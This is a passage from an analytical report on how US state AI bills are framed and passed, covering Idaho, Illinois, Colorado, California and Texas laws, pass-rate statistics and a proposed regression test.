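Idaho's House Bill 118 concerned tools that estimate whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Judges can use these estimates when they set bail. Two legislators, the Republican Greg Chaney and the Democrat Cherie Buckner-Webb, introduced the bill in February 2019 and presented it as protection against racial bias. "Nobody wants to see racial bias baked into our system," Chaney told the television station KTVB (*Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*).

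The first version of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned the tools until testing showed them to be "free of bias". They had to predict equally well for legally protected groups and everyone else, with balanced error rates. Opponents objected in committee, where Representative Hartgen said the tools did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, for the state's criminal defence lawyers, argued that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, and that the bill would block reform because of "a theoretical potential problem".

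The sponsors changed their argument, and Chaney told the committee that the problem was that no one could know how much weight a tool gave each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, called transparency the heart of the bill. The Idaho Legislature's final text has no bias test, but it opens the records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from claiming trade secrecy to withhold the records in court cases.

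According to the Idaho Legislature, the House passed the amended bill by 66 votes to 2, with Hartgen in favour, and the Senate passed it by 33 to 0. After a further Senate amendment, the House passed it again by 60 to 0. Jacobson and colleagues credit the shift in focus from racism to secrecy, because people who denied that the tools were racist could still object to secret software. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The lawsuit interested some legislators who had opposed the bill and moved the debate from criminal justice to the government's use of AI.

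Chaney has given other reasons for dropping the bias test. MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools* reports him saying that the committee got "bogged down" in how to validate a tool. But in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, Chaney (2019) writes that the tools' users practically admitted the tools could not pass the test, so the bill would have eliminated them, which he did not want. He seemed more willing to see biased tools eliminated in a later interview for MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*.

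If the bias test amounted to a ban, legislators may have objected to the ban rather than to talk of racism. The new framing and the milder provision were introduced together, so it is impossible to tell from the votes which of them gained support. The argument also did not follow party lines very closely. The sponsors came from both parties, the defence lawyers opposed the bill, and the ACLU of Idaho supported it, asking in *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) for yearly checks on the tools.

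The bail insurers had a commercial reason to take part, because they lose business if judges use scores to release people without bail. Clayton was central to drafting and amending the bill. Jacobson and colleagues conclude from this that an industry threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation. Chaney had expected the tools' developers to fight the bill, but John Arnold, whose foundation had built one of the most widely used tools, endorsed the transparency rules.

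### Illinois: consent first, race later

Jaime Andrade, a Democratic state representative, got the idea for the Illinois law of 2019 while studying data analytics at university, where he learned that employers used AI to analyse applicants' faces in recorded interviews. He told TechTarget, in *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*, that his bill sought "simple transparency". Employers would have to tell applicants about the AI, explain how it worked and get their consent.

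Supporters described the bill more as a protection of personal data than as a rule about hiring. Representative Williams, a Democrat, linked it to shared worries about surveillance, and Davidsmeyer, a Republican, agreed that it was a good "personal protection bill". Supporters avoided the subject of discrimination, but Mary Flowers, a Chicago Democrat, called the practice "racist artificial intelligence" and argued that the bill would give employers a cover for using it.

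Flowers lost, and the Senate then weakened the bill. The original text required employers to delete the videos within 30 days of finishing the hiring process. At the request of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, the Senate required deletion only if the applicant asked. The amendment also removed the requirements for written notice and written consent, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019). The House had passed the first version by 101 votes to 3 and accepted the weaker one by 115 to 0.

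Two years later, the legislature took up discrimination after all. House Bill 53 required employers that rely only on AI to choose people for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to the state. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, supported it, saying it involved no fee or certification and was merely "dipping our toe in the water". The bill had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans in both chambers voted against it, saying that reporting would burden small businesses. Jacobson and colleagues treat this small split as the start of a party divide.

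### Colorado: two laws in two years

In 2021 Colorado's legislature considered a bill on how insurers use AI and data to set prices. The sponsors presented the problem as discrimination against protected groups and did not switch to a less divisive framing. The debate became a familiar argument over racism and whether the market or the government should deal with it.

Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified for the bill, while ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed it or wanted major changes. No academics testified. Democrats passed the bill on a party-line vote. It requires insurers to test their own systems and report the results, but Jacobson and colleagues note that this requirement came without enforcement. They describe no change to the bill comparable to Idaho's.

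A year later the legislature regulated facial recognition, and some of the most vocal Republican opponents of the insurance law voted for the bill. Racial discrimination was now just one of several problems under discussion. The bill covered schools as well as police, and Jacobson and colleagues think covering both kept it from becoming another fight about crime. All six academics who gave evidence were in favour. A representative of the police chiefs' association also wanted a pause on new purchases, and the only opposing witnesses came from a security industry association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

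The final law paused purchases of face recognition technology by police and public schools, created a working group and set temporary rules. The researchers consider this strong regulation, much stronger than the self-testing that had united Republicans against the insurance bill. This fits poorly with their finding that mild measures attract both parties. Republicans may have been more willing to restrict the state than private companies, or they may have followed the lobbyists, who were united on the insurance bill, while few lobbied on face recognition.

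### Five laws and no failures

| Law | Main problem in the debate | Main requirement | Opposition in the final votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019 | Secrecy, after sponsors dropped bias | Open records | None |
| Illinois 2019 | Secrecy and privacy | Notice and consent | None |
| Illinois 2021 | Bias | Report applicants' race | A few Republicans |
| Colorado 2021 | Bias | Insurers test and report | Republicans, on party lines |
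| Colorado 2022 | Several, including bias | Pause on purchases | Some Republicans |

Republicans opposed the bills that were mainly about bias more than they opposed the others, which fits the researchers' argument. But all five bills became law, including the one with the most divisive framing, so the table can suggest how a framing affects the size of a majority but not whether it decides which bills pass. In Colorado in 2021, Democrats had enough votes without a framing that Republicans liked.

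Even in Idaho, where the sponsors changed the framing of a single bill, House support for the two framings can't be compared, because the House never voted on passing the bias version. It amended the bill on 27 February and voted on passage on 4 March. The bias version had only narrowly got through committee, so it might have failed on the floor.

Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose enacted laws because these have fuller records of testimony and votes, and because they wanted to trace how party divisions arise. *Andrade Bill Fighting Racial Bias in Predictive Data Analytics Passes House*, an announcement from Rep. Andrade's office, reports that the Illinois House passed HB 1811, but the bill is not among the 19 enacted measures. It may have stalled because of its framing or because the Senate ran out of time. Only a study that includes many failed bills, as the regressions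 on state legislation do, can begin to distinguish these explanations.

The four cases also differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause. They vary in problem, policy tool, witnesses and policy field, and the states have different majorities. Colorado's insurance and facial recognition debates turned out differently, but they had only the state in common. The claim that sponsors were shopping depends on the sponsors' intentions, which the researchers infer from bill histories, testimony and speeches. In the Idaho record, the argument visibly changes under pressure, but in Colorado the sponsors may have put schools and police in one bill simply because both could buy the same software.

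All this happened before ChatGPT, when state politicians dealt with AI mainly as a tool for scoring defendants, screening applicants and recognising faces. Clearview AI sent one witness to Colorado, and many legislators had no party line on AI to follow. Jacobson and colleagues think these conditions were already disappearing as developers organised their lobbying and the parties took positions. Colorado's broader AI act of 2024 came after that change, so the act's sponsors may not have been able to use the methods that worked for the facial recognition bill.

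A dropped framing could later return. Flowers had warned that consent alone would do nothing about discrimination, and Andrade said the 2019 law would not be the end of the matter. Illinois legislators later passed a bill that bans employers from using AI to discriminate by race or postcode. In *Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination*, Rep. Andrade's office describes the bill in terms much closer to Flowers's argument than to "simple transparency".

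## Statistics on which AI bills pass

The early state cases were all enacted laws, so comparing how often bills with different framings pass requires a collection that includes failed bills. Researchers have now assembled several such collections, mostly for the American states, which pass a larger share of their AI bills than Congress does.

### How many AI bills become law

The pass rate for AI bills depends heavily on which bills a tracker counts. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) uses a Vanderbilt University database in which 219 of the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 became law. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* (2025) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of over 1,000 bills and about 100 adopted measures for the same year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect private companies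 and leaves out subjects such as elections and public education. Legislators had passed 20 of its 210 bills, and a few of those 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision.

*From Proposals to Enactment*, by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, found 150 AI bills in Congress between 2017 and August 2025, of which three passed. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict what happens to a bill, gives the models a similar US enactment rate as a starting point.

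| Count | Bills | Became law or passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Federation of America, states, 2025 | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Cato Institute, states, 2025 | Over 1,000 | About 100 | Under 10% |
| Future of Privacy Forum, states, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 10% |
| Khan and colleagues, Congress, 2017–2025 | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, United States | 558 | 14 | 2.5% |

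Pooling state and federal bills can distort comparisons of pass rates between topics, because Congress passes a smaller share of its AI bills than the states do. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, sorted 1,804 state and federal bills by topic for the ACLU and Brown University. About 23% of the bills to create AI task forces were in Congress, compared with 8% of those on AI-generated content. Pooling would therefore lower the pass rate of task force bills more than that of bills on AI-generated content, even if state legislators passed both kinds at the same rate.

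### Why governance bills do best

The most detailed pass rates by subject come from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) recorded the status of 386 bills from all 50 states on 20 October 2025 and sorted about 20 kinds of bill into three themes.

| Theme | Passed | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible governance (114 bills) | 38.6% | 56% |
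| Transparency and trust | 15.5% | 80% |
| Protection of the individual | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |

Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills do well because they build institutions, which few legislators oppose on principle. A bill to protect individuals forces legislators to decide what is fair, for instance between patients and a health insurer that uses AI to review their claims.

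Most of the bills that had not passed were still pending. Of the 114 governance bills, 44 had passed, 64 were active and only six had failed. Among bills with a final result, 88% of governance bills and about 78% of transparency bills passed. The gap in pass rates between the two themes is 23 percentage points when all bills are counted and about 10 when only those with a final result are. Neither figure is quite right, since many "active" bills will lapse when a session ends.

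Agreement about a danger doesn't guarantee a quick law. In an earlier Brookings count, the most common bills in 2025 were those against AI-generated sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. None had become law by then, though hardly anyone defends such images. Employment was the only subject on which governors had signed a significant share of the bills.

Denford and colleagues also looked for combinations of state characteristics, such as income, education, business climate and the governor's party, that go with unpassed bills. States with a weak business environment or a less educated workforce tended not to pass their AI bills, and richer states had higher failure rates. This method compares states, so it can't explain why one bill passed and another in the same state didn't.

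The state differences cast doubt on the comparison of themes. The companion study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), found that large numbers of protection bills appeared only in rich, Democratic-leaning states with high poverty, such as California and New York. If richer states also pass a smaller share of their AI bills, protection bills will have a low pass rate even if legislators treat them like any other bill.

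### Party and the final vote

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines how individual state legislators voted. The study started from NCSL's list of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 (15%) became law, and found 32 recorded votes, mostly on final passage. Two coders classed a bill as consumer protection if its language concerned safeguarding the public from misuse of AI, banning illegal discrimination or promoting equal opportunity.

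The analysis of votes classified bills by whether their summary or introduction mentioned protecting people from AI. Of the statistical studies of passage, this one comes closest to coding a framing, because it uses each bill's stated purpose. But it puts privacy and bias in one category and ignores what members argued in debate. Summaries can also mislead. For example, the paper says that Idaho prohibits algorithmic bias in bail decisions, although the sponsors had removed the bias test before the bill passed.

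The regressions cover 3,003 votes, 1,710 of them on consumer protection bills. (The text's "over 1,700 votes" seems to refer only to the consumer protection bills.) They estimate how the chance of a yes vote varies with the member's party, ideology, chamber and committee, and with conditions in the state. On consumer protection bills, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely to vote yes than Democrats with the same ideology score (84% against 99.8%). More conservative members were also less likely to vote yes. On the other AI bills, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference.

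Even so, a chamber made up entirely of such Republicans would easily pass the average consumer protection bill. Leaders rarely schedule a final vote on a bill that will lose, and most bills die long before then. The 16-point gap therefore helps explain the size of majorities but is of very little use in predicting which bills become law.

The effective sample is also smaller than 3,003, because the votes are on only about 30 measures. At least three of these are resolutions. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), which predicted whether state bills on any subject would reach the floor, excluded resolutions because they are much more likely than bills to get there.

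Parinandi and colleagues found that votes on AI bills were becoming more partisan, dividing the parties less than other votes at first but more than the average vote by 2022.

They separately analyzed which states adopted an AI law in a given year. In the main model, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65% lower odds of adoption (coefficient −1.04, odds ratio 0.35). They suggest that legislators hesitate to pass AI laws when the economy is weak because voters think AI destroys jobs.

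If the study's explanation is right, fear of job losses can hold back AI laws even when no one mentions it in the chamber. But the study doesn't measure voters' fears or legislators' words, and a simpler explanation is that unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short. Higher inflation was also associated with fewer laws, but the study uses the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. With so few years of data, it is hard to separate the effect of inflation from the effects of other events in the same years.

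### Sponsors and committees

Other researchers have tried to predict whether a bill will pass from who supports it and where the legislature sends it. One analysis, presented at a political science conference in 2026, covered over 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2024. Bills in the sample were much more likely to pass if they had a larger coalition of supporters or a sponsor aligned with the governor, while the sponsor's own party made little difference.

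Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (2026), analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026. They used a two-stage hurdle model, which treats passage as two separate obstacles:

P(law) = P(floor vote) × P(law | floor vote)

The second term is the chance that a bill becomes law once it reaches the floor. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote. After that, alignment between the parties mattered most. The same study found that states enacted bills at eight times the federal rate.

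The committee result suggests that framing could affect which bills pass without appearing in the statistics. A sponsor who attaches a bill to a different policy field, as Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe, may also change which committee receives it. A regression that included the committee but not the framing would attribute the whole effect to the committee.

Of these studies, only the federal one tests subjects and political factors together. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin assigned the 150 bills to eight themes, including job security, data use, deepfakes and advanced AI, and found that none reliably predicted that a bill would stall. Only three bills passed, so the data could hardly have shown which subjects help a bill become law.

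They did report that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, the opposite of what the conference analysis found for the states, but the evidence is weak. They say they applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004 to account for their 12 predictors. The p-value for the number of sponsors is 0.027 and appears to be uncorrected, so the result would not meet the study's own threshold.

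The definition of stalling may also explain this. The study counts 89 bills as stalled in committee and 26 as receiving no action after introduction. A bill with many sponsors may be more likely to reach a committee and stop there, while a bill with one sponsor may receive no action at all. The first bill would count as stalled and the second wouldn't, although the first got further.

### Which provisions become law

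A bill's requirements are hard to infer from its subject. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) provides a finer comparison of 43 bills and laws on identifying AI-generated content, dated from January 2022 to early January 2025. Two researchers coded the documents, with a kappa of 0.86 for agreement between them.

Of the 43, six state bills and the EU's AI Act became law. None of the ten federal bills did. Most of the failed bills expired at the end of a session, but Louisiana's governor vetoed one, citing free speech and the need for more study.

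The 43 documents contain three kinds of requirement. Some bills require people who use AI for a particular purpose, such as a campaign advertisement, to label the result. Others require companies that provide AI models to mark everything the models produce, and a third group asks government agencies to develop standards. Four of the six state laws require labels from users, one requires marks from providers and one concerns standards. User labels were also by far the most common proposal, and were the only approach in 25 of the 43 documents. The mix of requirements in the laws is therefore much like the mix in the bills, and six laws are too few to show whether any type has a modest advantage in passing.

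In 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum saw a broader move towards milder provisions. Legislators proposed fewer duties such as impact assessments, which require a company to study a system's possible harms, and more transparency rules. Eight of the new laws and regulations require companies or professionals to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or subject to its decisions. This makes it hard to compare how well framings work, because a framing that sponsors usually attach to disclosure rules will look more successful than one they attach to impact assessments.

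### Copied wording

Text comparison can show where a provision came from. Pham and colleagues searched their 1,804 bills for language resembling three model bills, templates that organisations write for legislators to adapt. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), and one reportedly from the human resources software company Workday.

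Their software split each text into sentences, ignored those under ten words and scored how closely each pair of sentences matched. A bill counted as highly similar to the model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences had a match of 80% or more in the bill's text.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
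| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The method can trace detailed borrowing. For example, the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but omits the section on data security. Pham and colleagues suggest that critical press coverage and advocacy in 2024 may have contributed to the fall in Workday-like bills. The ACLU, which published the research, had endorsed the Act.

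Similarity alone doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four bills from that year resemble it. Unless legislators introduced those four in the last weeks of the year, some of the model bill's language probably came from earlier bills.

The 25 matches are about 1.4% of the sample, so these three templates account for few AI bills. Pham and colleagues tracked introductions but not outcomes, so their data don't show whether bills with borrowed wording pass more often. Their method separates a bill's wording from how its sponsor promotes it. Two sponsors could both promise to stop biased hiring software, one using text from a civil rights group and the other using text from a software company.

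### The 2026 sessions

In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws from 29 states by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 from 39 states by the same date in 2025.

Legislators were most active on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. They introduced over 100 bills and enacted 14, in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. A year earlier, only California and New York had enacted such laws. Most of the new laws require warnings that the chatbot isn't human, as well as measures against self-harm and sexual content for minors.

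Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, and Colorado scaled back the ones it had passed in 2024. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models, but by July 2026, only the Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill that year.

Federal policy and compliance costs, as well as framing, may explain why bills to protect children did better than bills to prevent bias. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws but listed child safety among the subjects to leave alone. A sponsor in 2026 could therefore expect less federal resistance to a chatbot bill than to a discrimination bill, whatever either sponsor said in debate. Putting a warning on a chatbot also costs a company much less than testing every system that helps to decide on loans or jobs.

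Brennen also found that only 31% of the 2026 laws had sponsors from both parties, about the same as in 2025. This qualifies the finding that agreement between the parties decides enactment. Other forms of agreement may matter, but bills can pass without joint sponsorship.

### How a framing can seem to work

None of these studies links how legislators described a risk in debate to whether their bill passed. Fábrega and colleagues recorded the harms that each document mentions, such as misinformation or interference in elections, but didn't compare pass rates by harm. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues coded risks in state committee reports. They cite research showing that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, but that doesn't connect the risks in a report to whether particular bills passed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*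 covers 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 but no failed bills.

A researcher who added framing data to one of these collections could still wrongly conclude that framing affects which bills pass. Suppose bills to study AI pass 40% of the time, bills that impose duties on companies pass 5% of the time, and framing has no effect on either rate. If legislators who talk about jobs mostly propose studies, while those who talk about bias mostly propose duties, bills framed around jobs will pass more often than bills framed around bias.

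| | Study bills | Duty bills | Laws from 100 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour framing | 80, of which 32 pass | 20, of which 1 passes | 33 |
| Bias framing | 20, of which 8 pass | 80, of which 4 pass | 12 |

Bills with the labour framing pass almost three times as often as bills with the other framing, a difference of 21 percentage points. This difference is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it would be highly significant in a routine test. But within each type of bill, the two framings have exactly the same pass rate.

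Real AI legislation contains enough study bills to produce this error. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 that were clearly about AI. They then used a language model, checked against human judgement, to classify what each bill would do. Regulation accounted for 61.7%, but one in four bills was purely procedural, only setting up a task force or asking for a study or report. For instance, a 2025 Connecticut bill would have created a task force on AI and the state's workforce. It would count towards the labour framing even though passing it would change nothing for workers.

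The same mechanism can hide a real effect. If a framing helps strict bills pass but sponsors rarely use it for study bills, its overall pass rate may look ordinary or even poor.

### The missing test

To separate the two, a researcher would need to know four things about each bill and estimate their effects together:

logit P(lawᵢ) = α + β·framingᵢ + γ·stringencyᵢ + δ·sponsorᵢ + λ·lobbyingᵢ

The term of interest is β, the difference in the odds of passage between framings when bills are equally strict and have similar sponsors and lobbying. The model would also need to adjust for state and year, since a bill introduced in New York in 2025 faces different odds from one introduced in Utah in 2020.

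Framing is the hardest variable to measure. Coders should not know whether a bill passed, and they should work from what the sponsor said when introducing it, because a sponsor may describe a finished law differently. Most state AI bills never reach a floor vote, and many have no debate to code. For those, researchers would need press releases or documents such as the memorandum New York sponsors attach to their bills.

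A simple stringency score could be 0 for a study, 1 for disclosure, 2 for mandatory testing and 3 for a ban. It should be based on the bill as introduced. Sponsors often weaken a bill to get it passed, so scoring the latest version would make enacted bills look milder than failed ones partly because they had survived long enough to be amended.

The state studies suggest recording the size of the sponsor's coalition and whether the governor belongs to the sponsor's party. The lobbying term would cover which organisations supported or opposed the bill and how early they did so, since a trade association may take a position only when a bill looks likely to pass.

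Controlling for stringency could hide part of framing's effect, because framing may influence a bill's provisions. In Idaho, the shift from bias to secrecy came with a weaker requirement. If the new argument led the sponsors to write a milder bill that passed more easily, a model that holds stringency constant would miss this. Running the regression with and without stringency would show how much the estimate depends on that control, but not whether the argument or the provision changed first.

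The test would also need about 900 bills with each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 15% to 20%, or about 250 to detect a rise from 15% to 25%. Langehennig and Roney's collection might supply enough for the common framings, but probably not for the catastrophic framing. In 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum named only five states with bills on the most powerful models.

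Even a large regression can't rule out that sponsors choose their framing according to the opposition they expect. Matching bills by text would help with the other main problem, differences in stringency. A researcher could use Pham and colleagues' software to find nearly identical bills in different states, whatever their source, and compare how their sponsors described them. The companion chatbot bills of 2026 are good candidates because many build on the California and New York laws. If one sponsor presented the text as child protection and another as privacy, the provisions could not explain a difference in their bills' success, though differences between the states still could.

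## What was kept and cut as four AI laws were made

Four laws changed enough to follow draft by draft: California's law on catastrophic risk, Colorado's on bias, a broad Texas law and the EU's AI Act. Across drafts of one law, the provisions change while the subject and usually the sponsor stay the same. Matching bills by text would do nearly the opposite, holding the provisions constant and varying the framing. These four laws are well known partly because of the fights over them, so they can't show how often legislators weaken AI bills in general.

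### California: the same danger, fewer duties

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and argued for it mainly by warning of catastrophe. The bill dealt with AI that could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance through a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

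The AI safety bill that Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to switch the models off. The Hill adds that the bill would have required safety testing of powerful models before release.

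In August 2024, after objections from Anthropic and others, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges over safety filings. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

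Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Taken literally, this is an argument for a broader law, but Michigan Public (2024) reports that he also thought the requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that he had approved 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, and that the other California AI bills he signed mainly concerned deepfakes and people's digital likenesses.

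After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in a June 2025 report they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. After the report appeared, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, then removed a requirement for outside audits in September. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

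| Provision | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes, published |
| Reports of safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |
| Liability | For serious harm or imminent threats | For breaking the act's own rules |

SB 53 keeps the catastrophic framing. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and lists AI that evades its developer's control among the causes. Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill from the same sponsor about the same danger. The obvious reason is that SB 53's provisions were milder, though by then Newsom's own experts had recommended something similar, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

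SB 1047 and SB 53 may also have been more alike than the table suggests. The commentator thezvi argued that SB 1047's safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. On that reading, Wiener kept the central duty and gave up the means of enforcing it. SB 53 is also narrower in scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

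### Colorado: a bias bill with European parts

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024 to reduce discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that build or use these "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies using them also had to run a risk management programme and write impact assessments.

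The first text contained duties that had little to do with bias. Developers of general-purpose models had to adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content, and AI-generated material had to carry a machine-readable mark. Much of this wording closely follows the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved four weeks earlier. The exemptions also match, including one for software that performs "a narrow procedural task". Legislators had cut the duties on general-purpose models and on marking content by the time the bill passed on 8 May.

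Yet the signed version, *Senate Bill 24-205*, is broader than the original in one way. The original covered only systems that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, for important decisions. The signed version covers any system that makes such a decision or plays a substantial part in one. If a manager pasted 50 job applications into an ordinary chatbot and interviewed the ten people it ranked highest, the original would not have covered the chatbot, but the signed version probably would. The legislature also added a right to appeal against an unfavourable decision.

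The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses at the bill's House hearing. Only one supported the bill, while 11 wanted amendments, four opposed it and one was neutral. The opponents included the Denver chamber of commerce, but also the state's union federation, the AFL-CIO, and a witness for the Alphabet Workers Union. The summary does not give the witnesses' reasons. Insurers, bankers and hospitals were among those asking for amendments, and the enacted law treated insurers and banks as compliant if they met other rules.

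Outside the hearing, the Colorado Technology Association told the governor that the definition of AI could describe all software, and that people would appeal against any decision they disliked. Consumer advocates complained that the bill did too little, and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology called its enforcement provisions "very weak", according to The Colorado Sun (2024). He also traced the bill's origins to a model bill by a human resources software company. Workday, whose model bill Pham and colleagues later searched for, said it had not worked with Colorado's legislators, though Rodriguez acknowledged the influence of a similar bill in Connecticut.

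Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations", as Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports, and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. He had told reporters that the late start left time for changes.

### Colorado replaces its act before it begins

The governor called a special session in August 2025 to address the budget and AI. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counts four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Rodriguez thought he had a deal to simplify the disclosures and redivide liability between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, according to the Alamosa Citizen, but it collapsed. He told Denver7 that business, consumer groups, labour and educators had agreed, but that "big tech" disliked the liability terms. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said only that the deal "fell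 short".

Legislators then cut Rodriguez's bill, SB 25B-004, down to a new start date of 30 June 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, took her name off it and urged colleagues to vote no (The Colorado Sun (2025)). CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of Colorado's AI bills, still describes SB 25B-004 as a law on disclosure and impact assessments.

In October 2025 Polis convened a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, technology companies and investors. The group unanimously proposed replacing the act in March 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Rodriguez's new bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May.

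| Provision | First text, April 2024 | Signed, May 2024 | Replacement, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Yes | No | No |
| Notice to people affected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of unfavourable decisions | No | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
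| Start date | July 2025 | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

Colorado's replacement law kept the provisions that a rejected applicant would notice but dropped most of the internal work required of companies to prevent unfair rejections. Companies must disclose when software materially influences an important decision, and explain an unfavourable one within 30 days. Victims of discrimination can still sue under older state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that courts will divide liability between the software's developer and its user according to fault.

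Support grew in both chambers between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the House passed the act by 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the Senate's final vote was 28 to 7. In 2026 the House vote was 57 to 6 and the Senate's was 34 to 1. Rodriguez said of the earlier law, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News (2026)). As in Idaho, the sponsor had changed both the argument and the provisions, so we can't tell from the votes which change mattered.

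In *A view from DC*, published on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls Colorado's 2024 act on AI decisions "never implemented" and expects the new act to take effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement is less certain because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that this suspension was still in place in October.

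Even the disclosure duties have opponents. The attorney general held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for another 12 months after the final rules, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the compliance costs. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

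### Texas: duties moved from companies to agencies

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, began with a bill much like Colorado's. HB 1709 would have required companies that developed, distributed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and some of them to write a risk management policy (Littler (2025)).

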